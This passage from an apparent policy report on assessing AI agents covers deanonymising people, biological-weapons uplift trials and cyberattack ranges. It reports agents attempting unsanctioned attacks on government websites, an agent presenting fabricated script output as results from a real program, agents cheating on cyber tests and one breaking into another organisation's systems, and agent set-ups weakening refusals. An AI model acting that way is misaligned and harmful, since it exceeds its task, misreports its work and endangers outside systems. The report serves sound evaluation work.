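Another objection is that agents invent findings, and they do make false matches. In Wen and Li's tests, when the right person appeared in the search results but the agent chose someone else, it usually named a specific, unrelated person. For six of the configurations, only 18% to 45% of the names agents proposed were correct.

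However, most of those errors came with low confidence. When Wen and Li kept only the names that the same six configurations marked as high confidence, between 89% and 97% were correct. An attacker can therefore easily filter out most of the invented names. Confidence labels are less reliable for some models and settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's "high" answers were right only 44% of the time, against 97% for its "very high" ones. Without web search, the precision of DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "very high" answers fell from 99% to 55%. Users need to test a model on people whose identities they know before they trust its confidence labels.

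On balance, false matches limit what a careful actor can do without human checking, but they give little protection against a careless one. They may also bring innocent people under suspicion.

### When a search for public data turns into an attempted hack

An agent can also cause trouble through the way it searches. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, a report from the AI research firm Transluce, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied records of requests that agents had apparently sent through public web services, including a Portuguese web archive. On 17 June 2026, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site with statistics on schools. One was a basic, failed attempt to bypass the database's normal filters.

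The agents seem to have been trying to answer a test question. The requests matched a task in DeepSearchQA, Google's benchmark for web research. The task asks which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to reported victims of race-related bullying. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of those fitted the question. This suggests that nobody told the agents to hack anything. If so, the attempt was an unsanctioned action, meaning one that falls outside an agent's assigned task and that nobody asked for or approved.

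Cable and colleagues also found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada on two days in May and June, apparently in search of divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of these contained attempted attacks. The attempts resembled earlier activity that the team had attributed to OpenAI, but the team did not confidently attribute them to the company. Other agents probed sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and five states, using aggressive methods short of hacking.

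The team found no case in these records of agents obtaining non-public information. The Department of Education reported no impact on its services, and Canada said it had no indications of a compromise, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026). The attempts were crude, and the researchers could see only the requests, not the agents' instructions or reasoning. Still, the agents tried to get past a government site's controls while looking for public information. A security team seeing such traffic can't easily tell a confused research agent from a hostile one.

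The case also complicates Stein's distinction between tools for reading and tools for acting. An agent that can only fetch pages can still send a hostile request, so removing its action tools isn't enough to make it harmless.

### How an agency can search for itself

An agency can learn what it exposes by running the same kind of search before an adversary does. Few appear to do this thoroughly. GAO found that eight of ten US defence organisations had not assessed threats across all the required security areas. Most looked only at operations security, which concerns clues about military activities. Nine of the ten did not consistently train staff in the risks of public information across those areas.

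The agency should start with questions an adversary would ask, such as where a ship will be next month or who can change the port's booking system. It also needs a sample of staff who have agreed to take part and whose details it can verify, because without known answers the team can't tell a real exposure from one the agent invented. The agent should have access only to what an outsider could see. The team should also limit which sites the agent can contact and how fast, to avoid repeating the Department of Education episode.

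Assessors need to test more than one model, with and without web search. Three open-weight models in Wen and Li's tests identified 15% to 28% of people without search, using what they had learned in training. Deleting a web page won't remove that knowledge, but it can still help, because search-enabled agents usually succeeded once the target appeared in their results. Even the best configuration found the target only 53% of the time.

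Staff should read the agent's full record as well as its final answer, because an agent may withhold a name that its searches have already exposed. When Wen and Li told agents to protect privacy, average accuracy on a sample of 143 interviews fell from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results.

The record also shows which details to remove. Masking names and other obvious identifiers protected few people in the same sample, since at least one model still identified 85% of them. Wen and Li then trained a small model on the records of earlier successful searches to mark the revealing phrases. Removing those phrases changed less than 3% of the text and cut average accuracy to 35%, compared with 62% for ordinary masking. A press office could use a similar tool before it publishes an interview or a staff profile,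 although the tool may remove the phrases that made the text worth publishing.

The agency should repeat the search after making changes, and again when much stronger models appear. It should also protect the results, because an adversary would want to steal a file that links staff to their homes, families and duties. Under the compilation rule, that file may need to be classified. Before the first search, the agency should therefore decide where the agent will run, who may read its output and when to delete that output.

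## Test whether research agents help people make biological weapons

A research agent can reduce the reading needed to make a biological weapon, as it could have reduced the reading for the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment. But anyone making one also has to handle living material without ruining it, obtain supplies and avoid attention, and an agent that reads and writes may not help much with these tasks. Assessors have tried to measure how much agents help by using written questions, agent tasks on a computer, probing by experts and controlled laboratory trials. The more realistic tests are slower and more expensive, so the most convincing evidence tends to be about the oldest models.

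Developers compare the results with their capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety report for the company's research agent, rates a model Medium if it can help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and High if it could meaningfully help novices create one. The Critical rating applies to a model that would let an expert develop a new threat as bad as the worst known ones, or that could automate the whole process. Anthropic has two levels, CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

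In February 2025 OpenAI rated deep research Medium, adding that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of helping novices. Five months later it released ChatGPT agent, which the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats as High, although the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI chose the higher rating because its earlier models were already close to the threshold and it wanted to allow for small gains slowly adding up. The High rating brought extra safeguards but did not stop the launch. The change therefore reflects OpenAI's willingness to act under uncertainty more than a measured jump in ability.

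### Written questions

Written tests are cheap, and testers can repeat them on every new model. By early 2025, models were already scoring high on them. Writing for METR (2026), a researcher who worked on the laboratory trial described below recalls that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties.

ChatGPT agent's results were more mixed. On 350 unpublished virology troubleshooting questions, it did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%. A multiple-choice test covered know-how that people usually pick up only by working in the field. Every model OpenAI tested scored above 63%, the 80th percentile among experts with PhDs, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, the models had to write a correction instead of choosing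 one. ChatGPT agent did best but scored below 42%, the median for 19 PhD scientists.

The models may have found multiple choice easier because they could eliminate a wrong option without knowing the right answer. The tests also covered different subjects, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Contamination can also raise scores. OpenAI had earlier reported that o3 scored 43% on the written corrections, just above the median scientist, but the score fell below that median after the company did more to stop the model from looking up answers.

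A written test is most informative when a model fails it, because a model that can't spot a basic error in a procedure won't be much help to someone carrying it out. A high score is harder to interpret. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had already passed the human average on the virology questions, and nobody concluded from this that its users could do virology. Experts also word the questions, so the test doesn't measure whether a beginner with a failed experiment could notice what went wrong and describe it, which they would have to do before a model could help.

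### Agent tasks on a computer

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI before launch. Its eight testers used a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained not to refuse dangerous requests, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do.

SecureBio tested whether browsing and combining sources let the agent answer questions that o3 could not. The agent failed 15 hard virology questions that o3 also usually got wrong. SecureBio then chose ten very difficult biology questions that o3 usually got wrong and that depended mainly on a thorough literature search. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

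Ten questions is a small sample. An agent no better than o3, with a 15% chance of getting each question right, would still get four or more right about one time in twenty. SecureBio also picked questions that suited an agent with strong search. The result is believable because it fits what the testers saw elsewhere, including more accurate citations to obscure publications, but it doesn't show that the agent is two or three times better at biology in general.

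Results on the practical computer tasks were similarly uneven. The agent got a perfect score in nearly every run of a routine DNA design exercise. It partly succeeded at a simulated task that involved evading an established control on dangerous organisms, and avoided a mistake that earlier models had made. Another task required a specialised biological design program, which the agent could not install or run. It wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as results from the real program. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same thing after similar failures.

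A would-be attacker who can't tell that the output is fabricated may spend months on it. Testers may also credit the agent with a false success if they grade only its final report.

The product also apparently changed during two of SecureBio's tests, and the agent began to answer after a single short step of reasoning instead of a long series of searches. Its scores dropped below o3's. A tester who didn't notice the change would have reported that agents make models worse at biology. Outside testers should ask the developer for a fixed version and record which version they used.

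The evidence so far concerns what an agent can do once it agrees to help. *Deep research brings deeper harm* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether research agents agree to harmful requests, including ones about biosecurity. It found that an agent could produce a detailed report on a request that the same model refused when used by itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that planning and carrying out a task in many steps weakens the model's safety training. The agents' reports were also more coherent and professional than the answers the models gave by themselves.

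A government can therefore learn little about an agent from a refusal test on a chatbot that uses the same model. The study doesn't show that the reports would work, because a polished document can still contain an error that ruins an experiment. It covers agents from 2025, so an assessor would have to rerun the test on current products.

### Probing by experts

Experts can follow up a strange answer, change the task and judge whether advice would work in a real laboratory. Two SecureBio virologists, with six and ten years of hands-on experience, spent about ten hours questioning ChatGPT agent. They found that a user could combine more parts of a job, from background reading to practical help, in one request than with earlier models.

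OpenAI also invited seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to work with the helpful-only version for three to five hours each. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It came close to an expert's standard at retrieving information and solving problems, but did worse at using tools, partly because of technical faults.

The specialists thought graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields would gain most, because they already have laboratory experience and can judge the agent's advice. The agent might reduce days of research to minutes for them. An undergraduate who knew some biology would still need practical laboratory skill and critical judgement. The agent also gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced user back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The specialists worried most about a resourceful novice who persists despite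 such setbacks.

A separate group of biology and chemistry experts from the company Signature Science asked whether the model could help design new threats. It could summarise published research well, but they found that it was not significantly more helpful than existing resources for designing something new, feasible and dangerous.

Expert probing is the best of the cheaper methods for finding out how a model fails, but the experts never see a novice at work. They have to guess what someone without their training would do with the same advice, and people who learned a skill long ago often misjudge how hard it is to learn. The trial with real novices made it possible to check those guesses.

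### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest and longest trial of this kind, over eight weeks from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience, and gave them all four hours of training in using AI. They then randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. For the second group, they blocked AI tools, including the AI-written answers in search engines. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

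Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours. Their five tasks modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

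The main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| Measure | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Success on a typical task, from a model that pools all five | n/a | n/a | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

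AI made no significant difference, and slightly fewer people finished with it than without it. But only nine people finished in total, which is too few to show much about AI's effect. If we hold the internet group's success rate fixed at 6.6%, the interval in the top row is compatible with AI cutting the rate to under 2% or raising it to about 17%.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and planned the trial around success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters separately predicted 12% and 27%. These forecasts overestimated how many novices would succeed and also implied that AI would more than double the success rate, which is a reason for caution about any expert's view of how much novices would gain. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing.

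The partial results are more favourable to AI. People with AI grew cells about six days sooner. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at this task against 63% of the other group, a statistically significant difference. When the team broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The pooled estimate is 1.42, with a probability of about 86% that AI helps on a typical task. The team devised this analysis after the low completion rates became clear, so it carries less weight than the preregistered measure.

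Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between week two and week eight, those with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed in the cell culture task. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to ask about.

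The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some of the work, so real attackers would face more obstacles than the participants did. But they might have more time, more money and better tools. The models date from mid-2025, and participants had access even to GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst case or what AI with additional tools could do. Today's agents would fall into the latter category.

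### Did the novices lack skill or good advice?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) uses the trial's conversations and laboratory notebooks to check a common explanation for why the novices failed, which is that they lacked hands-on skill that no text could supply. The researchers, who work with SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, looked at one of the three core tasks, in which participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a list before assembling them by hand.

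The models often gave wrong advice on a step that required no laboratory skill. The original analysis had suggested that the laboratory work was the obstacle, because 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the right ones, but only 12, about one in five, succeeded. However, many had hedged by requesting several pieces, and the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Four others used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29 people, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

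If all 60 had used the right pieces and method and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who avoided or caught the bad advice may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, it shows how much of the trial's weak result could come from errors a better model would not make. The team found that 2026 models no longer make several of those errors and cope better with badly written questions. This suggests the advice has improved, but only a new trial could show whether novices would do better with it.

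No one appears to have published a later laboratory trial with novices. A new trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. It would need fewer people if it registered the smaller steps in advance as its main measure, since many more people complete those.

### How high test scores and a null trial fit together

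The two results are compatible because a good answer doesn't guarantee a successful experiment. Suppose a task involves ten decisions and a model gives the right advice on each one 90% of the time. Someone who can't recognise bad advice would get all ten right 35% of the time, while someone who catches half of the errors would get them all right 60% of the time. The model would score very well on a written test in both cases, but the more experienced user would gain far more from it. Trying again helps only if the user can work out which decision was wrong.

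Lab work also takes physical skill. Models are poor at showing someone how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like, which may be why participants preferred videos. Because almost nobody in either group finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. So o3 could outperform most virologists on a written test and still give beginners little measurable help that same summer.

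People who find the trial reassuring conclude that laboratory skill is still a real barrier and that written tests exaggerate the danger. They can add that the steps the trial left out would make success even rarer. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so governments shouldn't count on inexperience to protect them. The trial gives this some support. More than half of the novices without AI grew cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor.

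A gain in the laboratory may not raise the real risk by as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A smaller increase in risk seems sensible, since most people would still lack the intent or materials, or struggle to keep the work secret, but the doubling is a judgement that nobody can check against data.

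I don't think this evidence shows that either camp is right about today's models. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn beginners into virologists, but weak evidence about agents at the end of 2026, which make fewer mistakes and can do more of the computer work themselves. An assessor can reasonably treat missing information as a low barrier for anyone with access to a model without safeguards, and basic laboratory skill as a weaker barrier than many people assumed. The most recent measurement for the harder laboratory steps is more than a year old.

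### The judgements on Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Developers have meanwhile moved on to a more demanding threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities. The model differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic released it with expanded biological safeguards.

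In November the company reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's account of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on a research scenario with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. If the teams used all 16 hours, or two working days, they worked about seven and a half times as fast with the model, compared with about four times with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other thought they couldn't have finished in time without it.

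Those figures are estimates and opinions, with no control group to check them against. The reports also scored poorly for feasibility, and none in these exercises has received more than 3 out of 10. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but had poor judgement about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. A team could therefore reach a bad plan much sooner. If the team already has an expert who can reject bad plans, the saved time might help a great deal.

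The decision relies heavily on this kind of human judgement. In a review of the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that most of Anthropic's case depended on the models failing to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice in exercises with people. These failures are evidence, but they are harder to score than a written test and might disappear with a better model or a cleverer user.

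The wording of the threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the older text concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The newer text requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. A model that greatly speeds up a competent team without replacing any of its experts could therefore meet the old threshold but not the new one, although Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Mythos 5.2's results look something like this case. Anyone comparing judgements from different months needs to know which wording applied to each.

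A rating also doesn't cover who can use the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The difference in risk therefore depends on how well the safeguards and the vetting work.

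Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross CB-2, but doubts that these methods would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Mowshowitz also asks what score would have triggered the threshold. A government reviewing such a decision should ask the developer to name that score before the next round of tests, because afterwards the developer could easily explain why any score was not high enough.

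## Test how much of a cyberattack an agent can carry out alone

Cyberattacks are much easier to test than biological weapons. Evaluators can build a computer network, let an agent attack it and record how far the agent gets. One attempt at a well-known simulated attack costs about $85 with a leading model from late 2025, so evaluators can run it ten times for every new release. There are four main kinds of test, and the more realistic ones cost more to build.

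### From puzzles to live defenders

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle in which the agent has to exploit a weakness in a small target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic began its cyber testing in February 2025 with 40 such puzzles. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its own puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them. No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI also has six tasks that it expects to take an expert more than eight hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. These tasks can therefore no longer distinguish between the best models.

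Vulnerability tests use real software. In some, the agent gets a known flaw and has to write an exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner has not allowed. In others, the agent has to find the flaw too. Anthropic gave its models code from 228 open-source projects without any clues. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 each caused at least a crash on about 80% of the targets, so a simple count of flaws would have made them look equally dangerous. But Mythos 5 produced 13 complete exploits and Opus 5 only four.

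When a test uses known software flaws, a model may have seen the solutions in training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

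A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing attack and defence. In a range, an agent has to link many steps, remember what it has found and recover from its own mistakes. The security testing company Irregular explains in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives similar reasons for the institute's move from puzzles to ranges.

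The most realistic test is an exercise against live defenders, who watch the network and respond. The RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that assessments probably need such defenders now that agents have outgrown simpler settings. These exercises are expensive. Their results also depend on the defenders' skill, so an agent that loses to a large bank's security team might still beat a small port's.

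### How the choice of score changes the verdict

Evaluators commonly use four scores. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that reach the goal, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. Steps completed measures partial progress, and cost per success is the total cost divided by the number of successful attempts.

Suppose two agents each attack the same 32-step range ten times. The figures are illustrative.

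| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one try | 30% | 10% |
| At least one success in the ten tries | Yes | Yes |
| Average steps completed | 16 | 24 |
| Cost per attempt | $85 | $10 |
| Cost per success | $283 | $100 |

A spy agency with one chance at an important target would choose Agent A, but a criminal gang with hundreds of possible victims would choose Agent B because it produces almost three times as many successes for the same money. Agent B's failed attempts also reach about step 23 on average, while Agent A's stop around step 9. If the same obstacle causes all of Agent B's failures, one modest improvement could turn most of them into successes.

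Real results can differ just as much depending on how evaluators count success. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in 59% of attempts on CyScenarioBench, a set of long simulated attacks. It also succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, so a headline could accurately report either 59% or 90%.

Cheating can also inflate any of these scores. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents working on a cyber test broke into another organisation's systems. Evaluators therefore have to check how an agent reached the goal before counting the attempt as a success.

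### The baseline in July 2025

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, none of the models it tested could complete its main simulated attack unaided. The company built a small copy of an online retailer's network, with sensitive data in a cloud store as the target, and tested ChatGPT agent, o3 and o4-mini under three conditions, with 30 trials in each. In the first condition, the models got only the goal and access to a first machine. In the second they also got a rough plan, and in the third they got part of the code for a solution. OpenAI reports that no model succeeded under the first two conditions, but all three succeeded reliably with the code. The agents might already have been useful to an expert who could write that code, but a novice would have made almost no progress with them.

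Thirty failures in a row don't rule out a useful ability. A model with a 9.5% chance of success would fail 30 times running in about one of every 20 such tests. If an attacker gave that model 12 independent tries, it would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation in this case, because the record of completed steps shows that the unaided models usually found two of the servers and then struggled to go further.

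Records of the steps an agent completes can also be misleading. ChatGPT agent found one username more often than the other models, probably by guessing it. OpenAI also excluded some necessary steps from its count because it could not detect them reliably.

### AISI's range results in 2026

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

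| Model | Published in 2026 | Completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | July | 8 of 10 | Not given |

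Ten attempts are too few to rank these models precisely. Three completions in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and eight are compatible with a rate of about 44% to 97%. AISI considers Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview similarly capable. The change over time is much clearer, since no model had finished the range before April 2026 and models from three developers had done so by late July.

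Two other ranges have proved harder. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Only Mythos Preview has completed it, and the model's later version did so in three of ten attempts. The first version got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

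Doing Life resembles The Last Ones but adds basic protections, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model in AISI's tests has completed all 23 steps. In the findings Anthropic published with Opus 5, that model's best attempt reached step 22, while the best attempts by Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview reached step 21. On average, though, Opus 5 completed fewer steps than either of them.

The token budget also limits these results. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached 100 million tokens and expects that a larger budget would help. A state could afford a hundred times that budget for one important target. The completion rates therefore probably underestimate how often an agent would succeed for such an attacker, provided the target is as weakly defended as the range.

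AISI does not appear to have published range results for models released since July. Irregular's September tests partly fill the gap. OpenAI's best score on CyScenarioBench roughly doubled, from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra. Anthropic reports 47% for Mythos 5 and 34% for Opus 5, but on nine of the benchmark's challenges, so those scores can't be reliably compared with Astra's.

### Cheaper and open-weight models

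In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on puzzles, but only one from almost seven months earlier on cyber ranges.

AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed The Last Ones once, about three months after AISI first reported a completion by any model. It was further behind on other scores. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an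 attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Anyone who claims that open models are "three months behind" therefore has to say which score they are using.

Kimi K3's one completed attack may matter more to criminals than Opus 5's eight. The evaluators tested the American models with their main safeguards off, but the public gets them with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed reports, so it can no longer withdraw the model or see how people use it.

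Models also differ widely in price. At advertised prices, a full attempt at a range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. None of these models completed the attack on The Last Ones. On puzzles that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. A criminal who needs thousands of simple tasks done would care more about that difference than about which model gets furthest on a range.

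Dividing work into narrow tasks can make up for some of a weaker model's shortcomings. UK government teams that used AI to look for flaws in their own code found that many models at or near the frontier performed about equally well if people divided the work this way. That finding may not extend from scanning code to a long attack in which each step depends on the last.

### What a range leaves out

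AISI's ranges start after the attacker has entered the network, and their designers deliberately left a path to the goal. The Last Ones, one of these ranges, has no active defenders or defensive tools. An agent loses no points for actions that would set off an alarm, so it can fail at the same step many times and still receive full credit when it succeeds.

Suppose an agent would always finish a 32-step attack if undisturbed, but each step has a 5% chance of alerting someone who removes it from the network. It would finish only 19% of the time. If the chance of an alert were 1% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. Based on these illustrative numbers, the quality of a target's monitoring could matter more than the difference in ability between two leading models.

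In Irregular's tests of single skills, Astra also improved least at avoiding detection. It succeeded in every attempt at network attack tasks but in only 52% of evasion attempts, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Google DeepMind's earlier tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better at avoiding detection than at exploiting flaws. The tests differ, but evasion now seems to limit agents more than exploitation does.

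Ranges can also underestimate an attacker. The agent has to work alone within a fixed budget, while a real operator could step in when it gets stuck. Real, defended systems also contain mistakes. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to examine a test copy of the institute's own research platform and found several real problems, including a setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. People directed that search, so it is little evidence of what an agent can do alone, but it is a reason not to assume that a professionally run system is safe.

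An exercise with live defenders should record how long the agent went unnoticed and what it achieved before they removed it. Evaluators should also run the exercise with human attackers. Otherwise they can't tell whether the agent did well or the defenders did badly.

### Judging the claim about Mythos and classified systems

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos had penetrated almost all the classified systems in a test within hours. He attributed the account to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's Cyber Command. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, no government agency had publicly confirmed the account.

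Rudd was well placed to know the result, and Warner to hear it, but the public account was second-hand, and "found a way in" can easily become "got in" when someone summarises a result aloud. Later reporting by the Associated Press (AP) suggests that something like this happened. Capacity reports that a source told the AP that Mythos found some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing* attributes the same correction to US officials and describes the test as a controlled exercise with Mythos Preview. The test was connected to Project Glasswing, a partnership through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to the model.

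With that correction, the result belongs with the vulnerability tests and is no longer evidence of a completed attack. Finding a flaw in almost every system is also not very surprising. If a system has 100 components, and the model has a 3% chance of finding a flaw in each, it will find at least one flaw 95% of the time. This is the same calculation as the "any of k tries" score, with components in place of attempts, and it doesn't measure how serious the flaws are.

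The reporting does not establish how many systems the exercise covered, whether the model could read their source code, or how much people helped it. It also doesn't include a comparison with a human team working for the same number of hours, so nobody can calculate uplift from it.

An assessor should also be careful about treating later events as confirmation. On 12 June, the day after Warner spoke, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the department cited an undisclosed security concern, which was later described as a narrow way round the models' safeguards. Getting round a model's safeguards is a different problem from finding flaws in classified systems.

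An assessor could fairly report that a senior senator relayed an intelligence chief's account of a break-in, and that later reports supported only the part about Mythos finding flaws quickly. That part is reasonable to believe because other tests show the same ability. The senator's account adds very little evidence that Mythos could take over a classified system by itself.

### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

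The title of *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is their name for what these abilities might become: AI systems that can plan, execute and sustain sophisticated cyber operations with little or no human direction. There is much more evidence for some of the three abilities than for others.

Agents have shown they can plan and execute an attack on a small, weakly defended network once they are inside it. They can also find and exploit previously unknown flaws in real products. Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges that used current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, including one that revealed a flaw in a widely used database system. It did not solve most of the medium and hard challenges, or any in the top "Elite" category.

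It is less clear how well agents can attack well-protected targets on their own. In September 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra was its first model to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets.

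Both findings can be true, because a browser is a smaller target than a whole organisation with a security team, and the companies may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI's published evidence mostly concerns the first condition. It doesn't include how much the experts guided the model, which matters because the threshold excludes human intervention.

The evidence is weakest that agents can sustain an operation. A real campaign might require an agent to stay hidden for weeks, regain access after defenders remove it and keep its own computers running. The Last Ones represents about 20 hours of expert work, with no defenders watching. The nearest real example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Just Security, a Chinese state-sponsored group automated 80% to 90% of that operation, which had about 30 targets. People did the rest, and the percentage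 doesn't show whether the campaign could have continued without them.

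## Use real attacks to judge which states, criminals and individuals gain

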